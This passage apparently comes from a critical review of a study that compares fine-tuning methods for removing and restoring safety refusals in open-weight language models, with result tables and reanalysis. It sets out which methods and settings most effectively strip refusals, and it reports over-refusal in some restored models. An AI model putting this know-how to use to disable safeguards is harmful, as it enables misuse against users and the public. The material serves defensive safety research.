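| IA3 | 0.520 | 0.560 | 0.338 | 0.021 | 0.360 | 0.473 |
| DPO | 0.415 | 0.596 | 0.427 | 0.226 | 0.416 | 0.479 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.759 | 0.726 | 0.493 | 0.024 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
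| QLoRA | 0.682 | 0.755 | 0.639 | 0.109 | 0.546 | 0.692 |
| LoRA | 0.736 | 0.781 | 0.754 | 0.089 | 0.590 | 0.757 |
| Full-parameter SFT | 0.737 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.513 | 0.711 | 0.777 |
| ORPO | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.689 | 0.796 | 0.754 | 0.741 |

The original Mistral model already gave unsafe answers to more than half of the 1,900 questions, so it had fewer refusals to remove. The original Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to only 41.

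All four SFT adapters also had little effect on Gemma 2. QLoRA, the most effective of them, brought the model's score to 0.109, and IA3 had no effect. ORPO brought it to 0.796, higher than ORPO's score on any other model.

ORPO's lead depends on the Gemma 2 result. Its average is 0.164 higher than LoRA's. Gemma 2 contributes 0.177 to that difference, and the other three models together contribute −0.012. On Llama 3.1, ORPO produced 42 more unsafe answers than LoRA out of 1,900. On Mistral it produced 13 fewer, and on GLM-4 it produced 122 fewer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that LoRA and QLoRA perform on a par with ORPO once Gemma 2 is left out, but in their summary of findings they call ORPO the most effective method without this qualification.

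The methods would be hard to rank by their scores on Llama 3.1 and Mistral in any case, because several seem to have reached a ceiling. Eleven of the 28 scores for altered models fall between 0.735 and 0.802, and none is higher. Some test questions probably draw a harmless answer even from a model that no longer refuses anything. Two methods that reach this ceiling look equally strong, even if one would do better on a model whose refusals are harder to remove. The scores on GLM-4 and Gemma 2 separate the methods more clearly, but the ranking differs between the two models. LoRA did somewhat better than ORPO on GLM-4 and far worse on Gemma 2.

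DPO's ranking is clearer from the table than from the text. Zhang and colleagues place it in a second tier with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, which they say ranges from 0.48 to 0.59. But DPO's four scores in the table average 0.416, which is below that range and closer to IA3 than to LoRA. Elsewhere they call both DPO and IA3 largely ineffective for removal, which fits the table better. On the three models other than Gemma 2, DPO and IA3 averaged nearly the same, at 0.479 and 0.473.

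Gemma 2 is again an exception. DPO raised its score from 0.022 to 0.226, a larger gain than any of the SFT adapters achieved on Gemma 2 and DPO's largest on any of the four models. Since LoRA hardly changed Gemma 2, DPO was not simply a weaker version of LoRA, although it was weak overall.

### Training every weight

Zhang and colleagues added full-parameter SFT to test whether ORPO's advantage came from its loss or from the number of weights trained. ORPO trained less than 1% of the weights and still had a higher average than full-parameter SFT, 0.754 against 0.711. They concluded that the loss was the key factor.

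The comparison supports part of that conclusion. ORPO with a small adapter had a larger effect on Gemma 2 than full-parameter SFT, so a method does not need to change many weights to remove this model's refusals. But the number of weights may also matter, since with the same SFT loss and data, Gemma 2 scored 0.089 after LoRA and 0.513 after full-parameter training. The 0.513 score also contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that only ORPO was effective on Gemma 2.

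ORPO's lead again comes from Gemma 2. On the other three models, full-parameter SFT averaged 0.777 and ORPO averaged 0.741. Zhang and colleagues did not report full-parameter SFT's learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. They also did not measure the general abilities of the models it produced, so those models may have lost more ability than the ORPO models did.

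A more direct test of ORPO's loss would drop the odds-ratio term by setting its weight $\lambda$ to zero and keep everything else the same. ORPO would then become SFT with the same adapter, software and learning rate. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, so they cannot say how much of the result on Gemma 2 came from the odds-ratio term and how much from the other training settings.

### General ability after removal

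The first row of the table gives the original models' average scores on the four utility benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other rows give the change in points after each method.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (score) | 76.4 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 74.7 |
| LoRA | −8.7 | −4.2 | −8.7 | −3.0 | −6.2 |
| QLoRA | −7.6 | −7.0 | −4.7 | +0.2 | −4.8 |
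| ORPO | +0.7 | −3.1 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| AdaLoRA | +1.0 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| IA3 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| DPO | −0.2 | +2.0 | +0.1 | +2.2 | +1.0 |

LoRA lowered utility by about six points on average and ORPO by about one. This smaller drop is the best argument for ORPO on the three models where LoRA matched its unsafety score. On Llama 3.1, though, AdaLoRA did as well as ORPO, with almost the same unsafety score and slightly higher utility.

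Zhang and colleagues trace most of the loss under LoRA and QLoRA to Llama 3.1, which stopped following the benchmarks' format instructions. After LoRA training, 21.62% of its answers to the yes-or-no reading questions were not in the required form, and its score on them fell from 85.20 to 66.12. Some of that fall is therefore due to formatting errors and not to worse reading. GLM-4 lost just as much on average, but Zhang and colleagues report no format problem for it. They do not explain why its score for everyday physical reasoning fell from 84.33 to 68.06.

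Hossain and colleagues set a 10% limit on lost ability. If that limit applied to the knowledge test used here, only LoRA on Mistral would exceed it of these models, with a loss of 11%. ORPO's largest loss on that test was 2%.

DPO evidently did no measurable damage to the models' capabilities, but it also changed their answers to harmful questions much less than LoRA or ORPO did. The average score on the four capability benchmarks rose slightly, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that removal training may sometimes restore abilities that safety training had restricted. Most of the apparent gain comes from mathematics, chiefly on Mistral, whose score rose from 50.00 to 62.50. The mathematics test probably had only 64 questions, because every score is a whole multiple of 1/64. Mistral's gain would then be eight more correct answers, each adding 1.6 points to its mathematics score and 0.4 to its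 four-benchmark average. Without mathematics, the average is 76.9 for the original models and 77.0 after DPO.

### Computing cost and amount of data

The SFT methods were generally the fastest. ORPO took slightly longer, and DPO took much longer than ORPO, as expected, because DPO also has to run the reference model. Zhang and colleagues judged QLoRA the most efficient method because it trained quickly and used little memory.

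DPO and ORPO used less memory than every SFT method except QLoRA, even though they process two answers for each question. The software may explain this, since Zhang and colleagues used AutoTrain for DPO and ORPO and a different library for the SFT methods. AutoTrain compresses the model to 4-bit precision by default, according to its documentation, Hugging Face's *LLM Fine Tuning Parameters*. DPO also does not need a second copy of the model in memory when it trains an adapter, since switching the adapter off restores the reference model.

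Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they left the compression on. If they did, DPO and ORPO trained compressed models, as QLoRA did but LoRA did not, and QLoRA would be the closer comparison for ORPO. ORPO scored higher than QLoRA on all four models, though only by between 0.019 and 0.076 on Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4. With QLoRA as the comparison, the case for ORPO would depend a little less on Gemma 2.

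They also repeated the training with smaller portions of the dataset. LoRA needed the least data. With a thirtieth of the examples, its unsafety scores rose sharply on every model except Gemma 2, and they soon levelled off. ORPO and AdaLoRA rose more gradually, and ORPO ended higher than the other methods. DPO and IA3 had little effect at any dataset size.

Zhang and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so these curves show the effect of fewer training steps as well as less data. A method with a high learning rate can change a model in fewer steps, and LoRA's learning rate was much higher than ORPO's. The adapter matters too, because AdaLoRA was slower than LoRA at the same learning rate.

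### Different learning rates for SFT and preference training

All the SFT adapters used a learning rate about seven times that of DPO and ORPO. Comparing LoRA with ORPO therefore also means comparing two learning rates and two software libraries.

The difference in learning rate could have affected both safety and utility. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), models became more harmful as the learning rate rose, until the effect began to level off somewhere between the two rates that Zhang and colleagues used. Those models were trained on unusual but harmless examples, so the result is only weak evidence about training on harmful ones. If the same pattern holds, the lower rate made DPO and ORPO less effective, and at a higher rate ORPO might have matched or passed LoRA on GLM-4, though its small loss of utility might also have grown.

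Raising the learning rate can make an attack less successful. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, tried five learning rates on Llama 2, the highest ten thousand times the lowest. With LoRA and AdaLoRA, an excessive learning rate badly damaged the model's general abilities and could bring the attack success rate down to nearly zero. Gemma 2 probably did not suffer this damage under LoRA, since its utility fell by only three points. It seems to have remained capable and still refused.

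Zhang and colleagues mostly used the default DPO and ORPO settings from Hugging Face's library, which were not chosen with refusals or these four models in mind. The learning rate and adapter settings they list all match the documented defaults, but they trained for more passes than the default. They do not report $\beta$ for DPO or $\lambda$ for ORPO. The documentation gives 0.1 as the default for $\beta$ and lists no separate setting for $\lambda$.

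Default settings are a reasonable choice for studying what an attacker with little expertise could do. They are less suitable for finding the strongest method, because one method's defaults may be closer to its best settings than another's.

IA3's results show how much the choice of training settings can matter. It was the weakest method in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, raising the average unsafety score by only 0.07. Gong and colleagues chose settings separately for each method, model and dataset size, and gave IA3 a much higher learning rate than LoRA. With one set of 100 harmful examples, IA3 then raised Llama 2's attack success rate by 70 points from 2%, while LoRA raised it by 86 points. With another set of the same size, IA3's increase was only 10.7 points, so its success also depended on the data. Zhang and colleagues write that IA3 needs no hyperparameters (settings that the user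 chooses before training), but it still needs a learning rate.

LoRA may therefore still be able to remove Gemma 2's refusals, despite its low score. Full-parameter SFT removed many more of them with the same loss, and in Gong and colleagues' tests on other models, LoRA with well-chosen settings often matched full-parameter training and sometimes beat it. With one dataset, LoRA raised Llama 2's attack success rate by 73 points and full-parameter training raised it by 59. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a range of LoRA settings on Gemma 2.

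### No search and no repeated runs

Zhang and colleagues describe no search over settings and no repeated runs. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), a form that the conference asks authors to complete, they answered "yes" when asked whether they had discussed their search for good settings, but the appendix they cited gives only fixed values. They also answered "yes" when asked whether they had reported statistics such as error bars and made clear whether each result came from a single run, but their tables contain no error bars and they do not state the number of runs.

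Scores from repeated runs can differ by more than many of the gaps in the table. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on harmless data, five times for each model and dataset. They changed only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one seed gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another 0.82. Part of that spread arose because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with fixed settings, because of the computing required.

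The spread of 0.09 reported by Fraser and colleagues is larger than the gap between LoRA and ORPO on Llama 3.1, Mistral or GLM-4. It is also twice the gap between the average scores for ORPO and full-parameter SFT, although an average over four models should vary less than a single score. Fraser and colleagues used other models and harmless data, so their figure is only a rough guide to the variation here.

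It is much too small to explain ORPO's lead of 0.707 over LoRA on Gemma 2. ORPO also had by far the highest score on Gemma 2 when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second dataset, so its lead is unlikely to come from a lucky run. The different settings could still explain it, since they may have favoured ORPO both times.

Hossain and colleagues compared attacks more rigorously. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on lost ability. This makes the comparison depend less on a lucky choice of settings for one method. None of their nine attacks uses DPO or ORPO, so their results don't show how ORPO compares with well-tuned SFT.

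### DPO against ORPO

The experiment gives its clearest answer about DPO and ORPO themselves. They shared the same preference pairs, software, adapter size, learning rate and number of passes, so the loss was the main difference between them. ORPO had the higher unsafety score on every model:

| Model | DPO | ORPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.415 | 0.758 | 0.343 |
| Mistral | 0.596 | 0.774 | 0.178 |
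| GLM-4 | 0.427 | 0.689 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.226 | 0.796 | 0.570 |

At these settings, ORPO was better than DPO at making the models give unsafe answers. All four of these differences favour ORPO, and even the smallest is about twice the largest spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. ORPO's advantage does not depend on Gemma 2. Without that model, ORPO averages 0.741 and DPO averages 0.479.

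DPO and ORPO used the same learning rate, but a rate that suits ORPO may be too low for DPO. The tests with smaller datasets give some reason to doubt that this explains DPO's weakness. With Adam, the type of optimiser AutoTrain uses by default, the distance the weights can move is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. LoRA changed three of the models with a thirtieth of the data and a learning rate about seven times DPO's. If the runs used the same optimiser and number of examples per step, DPO on the full dataset could have moved the weights more than four times as far as LoRA did on the small one, yet it had much less effect on the unsafety score. This is a rough estimate, and only running DPO at several learning rates would settle the matter.

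The experiment also compares the two losses as wholes, so the scores cannot show which of ORPO's several differences from DPO mattered.

The unsafety scores also don't show whether DPO failed to remove refusals or removed them without replacing them with harmful answers. As in the three-answer example, a shift from refusal to evasion can lower the DPO loss, and the judges would count most evasions as safe. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the altered models refused. An examination of Gemma 2's internals on one harmful prompt suggested that DPO had weakened the refusal without producing an unsafe answer, so the scores may understate how much DPO changed the models.

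## Restoring refusals, and repeating the cycle

Although DPO was weak at removing refusals, it was often the strongest method for restoring them. Zhang and colleagues took the versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 that the six methods had altered in the removal experiment. They retrained each version with each of the six methods on each of two datasets, producing 144 retrained models. With the better dataset, DPO cut Llama 3.1's unsafety score almost to zero after four of the six kinds of removal, but it did not improve safety after removal with LoRA or QLoRA.

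### Training data and the grid of results

Both datasets are samples from public collections of preference pairs. The safe-rlhf sample has 950 pairs, 50 for each of 19 kinds of harm. The hh-rlhf sample has 500. The hh-rlhf collection has no harm categories, so Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to sort its pairs into ten categories and drew 50 from each. They wanted broad coverage because a defender doesn't know which harmful questions the attacker trained the model on.

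Zhang and colleagues kept the settings from the removal experiment, so they again trained the SFT adapters at about seven times the learning rate they used for DPO and ORPO.

In safe-rlhf and hh-rlhf, the preferred answer is only supposed to be less harmful than the other one, so it may be a refusal, cautious advice or an answer that is still somewhat harmful. This difference from the removal data, in which every pair contrasted an unsafe answer with a refusal, affects the results.

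Zhang and colleagues present the results as a grid, with a row for each removal method and a column for each restoration method. Each cell gives the change in score after restoration. For example, ORPO removal raised Llama 3.1's unsafety score to 0.758, and DPO restoration then changed it by −0.76, to about zero. In the tables of unsafety scores below, each final score is the earlier score plus the published change. Final scores can be off by 0.01 because the changes were published to only two decimals.

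### Llama 3.1 after training on safe-rlhf

The original Llama 3.1 had an unsafety score of 0.351.

| Removed with | Before restoration | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| QLoRA | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| IA3 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
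| DPO | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The five methods other than DPO gave similar results. Their 30 scores lie between 0.37 and 0.55, although the altered models started with scores from 0.41 to 0.76. None of the five restored Llama 3.1 to its original safety. Using DPO to remove refusals had done little damage, and all four SFT methods then made the model slightly less safe.

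Where DPO worked, the restored model answered almost none of the test questions unsafely, whereas the original had answered about a third of them unsafely. The restored model may have learned to refuse much more than Meta intended, or to give evasive answers, which the judges would also count as safe. Zhang and colleagues did not report refusal rates or over-refusal, so it isn't clear which happened. They checked the judges against hand-labelled answers from original and altered models, but not from restored ones.

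The failures after LoRA and QLoRA removal are hard to explain, because DPO completely repaired the model altered with AdaLoRA, which was just as unsafe as the one altered with LoRA. Removal had already damaged the general ability of the LoRA and QLoRA versions. Their utility scores were 67.7 and 68.8, while the other four versions scored between 76.2 and 77.5. DPO may work poorly on a model that has partly lost the ability to follow instructions, but six versions of one model are too few to establish this.

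The exception matters because, as Zhang and colleagues write, LoRA is among the most widely adopted fine-tuning methods. A company that doesn't know how someone removed a model's refusals could end up with a score of either 0.00 or 0.74 after using DPO to restore them. With ORPO, the score would be between 0.37 and 0.42. The company can test the result to find out which has happened, and it can keep a copy of the model to retrain with another method.

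### What restoration cost in utility

The next table gives the average change across the six altered versions of Llama 3.1. Unsafety is scored from 0 to 1 and utility from 0 to 100.

| Restored with | Unsafety, safe-rlhf | Utility, safe-rlhf | Unsafety, hh-rlhf | Utility, hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −0.22 | −2.5 | −0.10 | −14.3 |
| QLoRA | −0.20 | −1.9 | −0.06 | −6.8 |
| AdaLoRA | −0.21 | 0.0 | −0.07 | −3.6 |
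| IA3 | −0.15 | 0.0 | −0.04 | −2.3 |
| DPO | −0.40 | −7.9 | −0.25 | −5.9 |
| ORPO | −0.25 | −5.5 | +0.06 | −3.1 |

With safe-rlhf, DPO gave the largest average gain in safety and the largest loss of utility. Utility fell whether or not DPO restored safety. When refusals had been removed with LoRA, DPO left the unsafety score at 0.74 and lowered utility by a further 11.9 points, to 55.9, compared with 76.4 for the original Llama 3.1. When they had been removed with AdaLoRA, DPO eliminated nearly all unsafe answers, and utility fell by 9.9 points.

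AdaLoRA seems to offer the best trade-off in this table. It improved safety about as much as LoRA did, without reducing performance on average. But the model still answered more than 40% of the test questions unsafely, which a company might find unacceptable regardless of performance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO harms utility more than any other method. This holds for Llama 3.1 with safe-rlhf, but with hh-rlhf, LoRA reduced utility more than twice as much as DPO did. On Gemma 2, DPO reduced utility by only about one point on average with either dataset, while LoRA reduced it by 2.9 points with safe-rlhf.

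The paper reports only the average over the four benchmarks for restored models. In the removal experiment, much of Llama 3.1's apparent loss under LoRA came from answers in the wrong format, and the same could be true of some of the restored models' losses.

### The weaker results with hh-rlhf

Restoring refusals with hh-rlhf worked much less well. On Llama 3.1, DPO's average improvement fell from 0.40 to 0.25, and LoRA's fell by half. ORPO made five of the six versions less safe. It made only the version previously altered with ORPO safer, lowering its score by 0.14.

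DPO again did almost nothing after LoRA and QLoRA removal, and this time it did little after ORPO removal. It lowered that model's score by 0.11, while restoring with LoRA lowered it by 0.27, QLoRA by 0.24 and ORPO by 0.14. Zhang and colleagues write that DPO was best except after LoRA and QLoRA removal, which overlooks this case. DPO still did very well after AdaLoRA removal, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.07, and after IA3 removal, lowering it from 0.52 to 0.11.

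Retraining the version altered with IA3 using LoRA on hh-rlhf caused the largest loss of utility in the experiment. The utility score fell from 77.52 to 55.78, while the unsafety score fell by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to LoRA's effect on how well Llama 3.1 follows instructions.

They attribute the weaker restoration to the dataset's smaller size and narrower range of harms. With the number of passes fixed, 500 pairs also give about half as many training steps as 950. The experiment changed the dataset's size, range of harms and source along with the number of training steps, so it can't separate their effects.

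### Why retraining made Gemma 2 less safe

The original Gemma 2 had an unsafety score of 0.022, and most removal methods had barely changed it. The table gives the model's scores after retraining on safe-rlhf.

| Removed with | Before restoration | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| QLoRA | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
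| AdaLoRA | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| IA3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ORPO | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

ORPO was the only method that had removed most of Gemma 2's refusals. Four methods then each undid roughly half the damage, with DPO doing slightly better than the others, but none brought the model close to its original safety.

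The other five versions had few or no refusals to restore, and retraining often made them less safe. ORPO was the most harmful. It moved the version altered with IA3 from 0.02 to 0.42, though that version had been as safe as the original. LoRA and QLoRA also made all five versions less safe. Zhang and colleagues present this as a warning against retraining models with strong safeguards, but do not explain why it happens.

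ORPO left Gemma 2 with a score between 0.41 and 0.44, whatever its score before restoration (from 0.02 to 0.80), and left Llama 3.1 in nearly the same range. This may be because ORPO taught both models to answer in the manner of the preferred answers in safe-rlhf, and the judges would call around two-fifths of such answers unsafe. Imitating those answers would make a very unsafe model safer and a very safe model less safe. SFT imitates them too, and it moved scores in the same directions, though less uniformly. DPO has no imitation term, and it left four of the five versions slightly safer than before.

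Other results fit this account. Zhang and colleagues found that restored models had similar profiles across kinds of harm, whichever method had altered them, and concluded that the training data mainly determined the profile. The LoRA results also seem to fit. Training on 390 unsafe answers had brought the original Gemma 2 to only 0.09, while training on 950 supposedly safer answers left the five versions between 0.11 and 0.38.

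But even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, which may explain part of the rise in scores. Zhang and colleagues could have measured how much with a control, by retraining the same versions on harmless text, or on the same questions with a plain refusal as every preferred answer. The learning rate is an unlikely cause, because ORPO used the lower rate and raised the scores most.

A company that receives an untrusted model should measure the model's safety before retraining it. If the model already refuses most harmful questions, retraining it on pairs like these could do more harm than the attacker did.

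### Five rounds of removal and restoration

People can copy, retrain and republish an open-weight model many times. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of removing and then restoring its refusals, using ORPO throughout. Every removal used the same 390 pairs, and every restoration in the main experiment used safe-rlhf.

Removal and restoration both became less effective over the five rounds. The unsafety score after removal fell from round to round, while the score after restoration rose. Utility also declined modestly.

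Restoration soon stopped working when hh-rlhf replaced safe-rlhf. In the first round it lowered the unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds the score stayed at about 0.77 after both removal and restoration. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as resilient to further change, but this is the worst outcome for a defender because the model resists change when it is nearly at its most unsafe.

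Another version of the experiment reused the removal data for restoration, with the labels swapped. This restored safety better than either of the other datasets, even though it was the smallest. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why safe-rlhf worked better than hh-rlhf. The swapped data had two advantages: every chosen answer was a refusal, and the questions were the same ones used to remove refusals. A real defender could also use data in which every chosen answer is a refusal, but would rarely have the questions used for removal.

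The process was not reversible, even with the same pairs. As with safe-rlhf, scores after removal fell over the rounds and scores after restoration rose, until both levelled off.

Swapping the labels does not exactly undo the earlier training. In DPO, the two labelings give equal and opposite gradients at the start of a run, while the model still matches its reference. By the end of removal, the model has moved away from its reference and the gradient has changed in size. Restoration then starts afresh from the new weights, so its first step does not reverse removal's last step. The difference is greater with ORPO, because the SFT term trains the model to imitate unsafe answers during removal and the dataset's refusals during restoration. Llama 3.1 originally refused in its own words and answered some of the test questions, and the ORPO loss does not reward a return to that behaviour. Many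 different sets of weights would produce the dataset's refusals, and training stops at whichever of them it reaches.

Zhang and colleagues tested one model, one training method and a strict alternation between attacker and defender. They did not run ten rounds of training on neutral text for comparison, so some of the decline in utility may come from repeated fine-tuning of any kind.

The weakening of restoration fits a theory called elasticity. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises it, a model resists safety training and tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it. Each dataset influences the model in proportion to its size, and the pretraining corpus is vastly larger than any safety dataset. The theory could also explain why removal weakened, but only if the pretrained behaviour lay somewhere between that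 of the refusing model and that of the complying one. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### How merged adapters leave earlier changes in place

After each training run, Zhang and colleagues merged the adapter into the model's weights and began the next run from the result. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ of the original model. Removal adds a change $\Delta M_1$, and restoration freezes the sum and adds a second change, $\Delta R_1$. After $n$ rounds the matrix is

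$$W_{2n} = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta M_i + \Delta R_i\big).$$

Restoration trains a new adapter on top of $\Delta M_1$ without editing it, so the old change remains in every later version of the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these leftover changes build up and make the outcome hard to predict.

However, freezing does not by itself make the earlier change permanent. The matrix would return exactly to $W_0$ if $\Delta R_1 = -\Delta M_1$, and an adapter of the same rank could represent that, since reversing a matrix's sign doesn't change its rank. But the training data only favour safer answers to certain questions, and an adapter can produce those while cancelling only part of $\Delta M_1$ and adding other changes. Zhang and colleagues used a rank of 16, so ten adapters could together change a matrix along as many as 160 independent directions. The researchers did not measure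 how much of each removal the next restoration cancelled, or how far the weights ended up from the original.

If much of $\Delta M_1$ remains, a restored model may refuse plainly worded harmful questions but still comply when someone rewords them. Zhang and colleagues tested only plainly worded questions. A defender who has the original weights could avoid this problem by going back to them, but would lose whatever skill made the third party's version useful.

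### Restoring refusals with a single example

Other researchers have restored refusals with far less data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used SFT on a single example, in which someone asks how to bypass security checks and the model briefly declines. They used an algorithm to choose it from 256 refusals, looking for the one that would best restore the model's original behaviour on harmful questions without changing its other behaviour.

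They first fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on the one refusal for ten passes. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Using 1,000 harmful examples gave nearly the same results. Utility hardly changed. When the harmful examples were mixed with a useful task, such as writing database queries, Llama 3.1's score on the task fell by no more than 0.2 points after the repair. Adding more refusals gave little extra safety and lowered task scores noticeably.

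The choice of example mattered. On Llama 2, two general refusals brought the attack success rate from 95.2% to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. The single refusal also restored refusals in models with a hidden trigger. Fine-tuning had made Llama 3.1 comply with 92.7% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and the repair reduced this to zero.

This seems to contradict the results with safe-rlhf, where 950 examples left Llama 3.1 with an unsafety score of about 0.4 after SFT. The two scores are not comparable, since the original Llama 3.1 scored 1.5% on one test and 35.1% on the other. Still, the single example returned the model to its original level or below and safe-rlhf did not, most likely because the single example was a clear refusal, while the preferred answers in safe-rlhf were mixed. The good results with swapped labels support this explanation.

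Zhang, He and colleagues had in mind a company that sells fine-tuning. Unlike a company that receives a stranger's model, it has the original model and knows how the customer's data were formatted. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, an existing repair method failed badly on Llama 2 when the defender used the wrong prompt template, and repair with one short example could also be sensitive to the template. Zhang, He and colleagues did not include a test of over-refusal among their main measures. In a side experiment, they added the safety gradient directly to the weights, and when they scaled it up too far, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task scores dropped quickly.

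They compared their single-example method with seven others on a copy of Llama 2 that had been fine-tuned only on database queries, which had raised its attack success rate from zero to 15.4%. Their method brought the rate back to zero in about a minute. STAR-DSS also reached zero, but took 2.45 extra hours of GPU time. DirectionAlign, which resets some of the weights to their original values, lowered the rate to 2.1%, and Antidote, which prunes weights that seem harmful, lowered it to 10.8%.

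### Preference methods that add refusals

SafeDPO, a version of DPO designed for safety, deals directly with preferred answers that are themselves unsafe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs in which people have marked the more helpful answer and have separately marked each answer as safe or unsafe. They keep a pair if the preferred answer is safe. If only the other answer is safe, they swap the labels, and if both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then train with the loss

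$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m_\theta - (h^- - h^+)\Delta\big),$$

where $m_\theta$ is the DPO margin, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ are 1 if the chosen or rejected answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. When a safe answer faces an unsafe one, the model must separate them by an extra amount $\Delta$ to reach the same loss. For two safe answers the extra term is zero. Sorting the pairs did most of the work, since the model was already very safe with $\Delta=0$.

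The next table shows some of their results on XSTest, a test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble unsafe ones.

| Training | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful answer preferred | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, more harmless answer preferred | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

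Deleting the pairs with an unsafe preferred answer helped only a little. DPO learns from the contrast within a pair, and deletion removes many pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. SafeDPO keeps those pairs and swaps the two answers, so that the safe one is preferred. It got a perfect score but over-refused three times as often as DPO trained on harmlessness labels. In a separate test with human raters, SafeDPO raised the safety score from 0.43 to 0.94 but lowered the helpfulness score from 0.87 to 0.50, compared with the SFT model it started from.

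Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier version of Kim and colleagues' work to support their view that DPO restores safety well. But Kim and colleagues started from Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and taught it to answer safely rather than restoring safety it had lost. They used about 27,000 pairs, nearly 30 times as many as in safe-rlhf. Neither study tested SafeDPO's sorting rule on a model whose refusals had been removed. Gemma 2 would be a natural model to test it on, because the rule would discard the pairs with two unsafe answers.

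Two other projects used SFT before DPO, and both found that the two stages have different effects. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trains a small add-on for an existing model. The preferred answers come from a safer model and the rejected ones from the model that needs the patch. DPO alone made the model safer but its text worse, while SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little. SFT followed by DPO produced safe and fluent answers. In the Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, 32% to 45% of the answers to harmful prompts were rated high or medium quality after SFT alone, but few were after DPO was added.

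These results make the loss of utility after DPO restoration on Llama 3.1 less surprising. They also suggest that training on clear refusals with SFT before applying DPO might remedy it, though Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

### Repairs that avoid retraining the whole model

Some methods don't change the fine-tuned weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) attaches a small separate network that gives each prompt a safety score. Because the model's own weights stay frozen, the model should keep the skill it was fine-tuned for. Unlike methods that reset weights, HyperSafe doesn't need the original model once it is in service. Like screening requests, it helps only while a company runs the model on its own servers. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that needs no training.

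*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) retrains the model, concentrating on tokens favoured by the version from before safety training. This brought safety close to its earlier level and preserved utility in a model whose refusals had been weakened by ordinary instruction data, which is an easier case than deliberate removal.

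## How the model and the training data change the result

Zhang and colleagues set out to compare training methods, but in their removal experiment the choice of model made more difference than the choice of method. An analysis of variance, which divides the spread of scores among its possible causes, gives a rough measure of this. They did not report one, but it can be calculated from their published scores. Across the 24 unsafety scores for six methods on four models, the model accounts for about 55% of the spread, the method for 24%, and particular pairings of the two for 21%.

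Most of the model's share of the spread comes from Gemma 2. Without it, the method accounts for 70% of the spread and the model for 18%. These percentages apply only to these models and settings, and part of the model's share reflects how unsafe each model was before training. They also don't measure the effect of the training data, because every method used the same harmful examples.

### A second set of harmful examples

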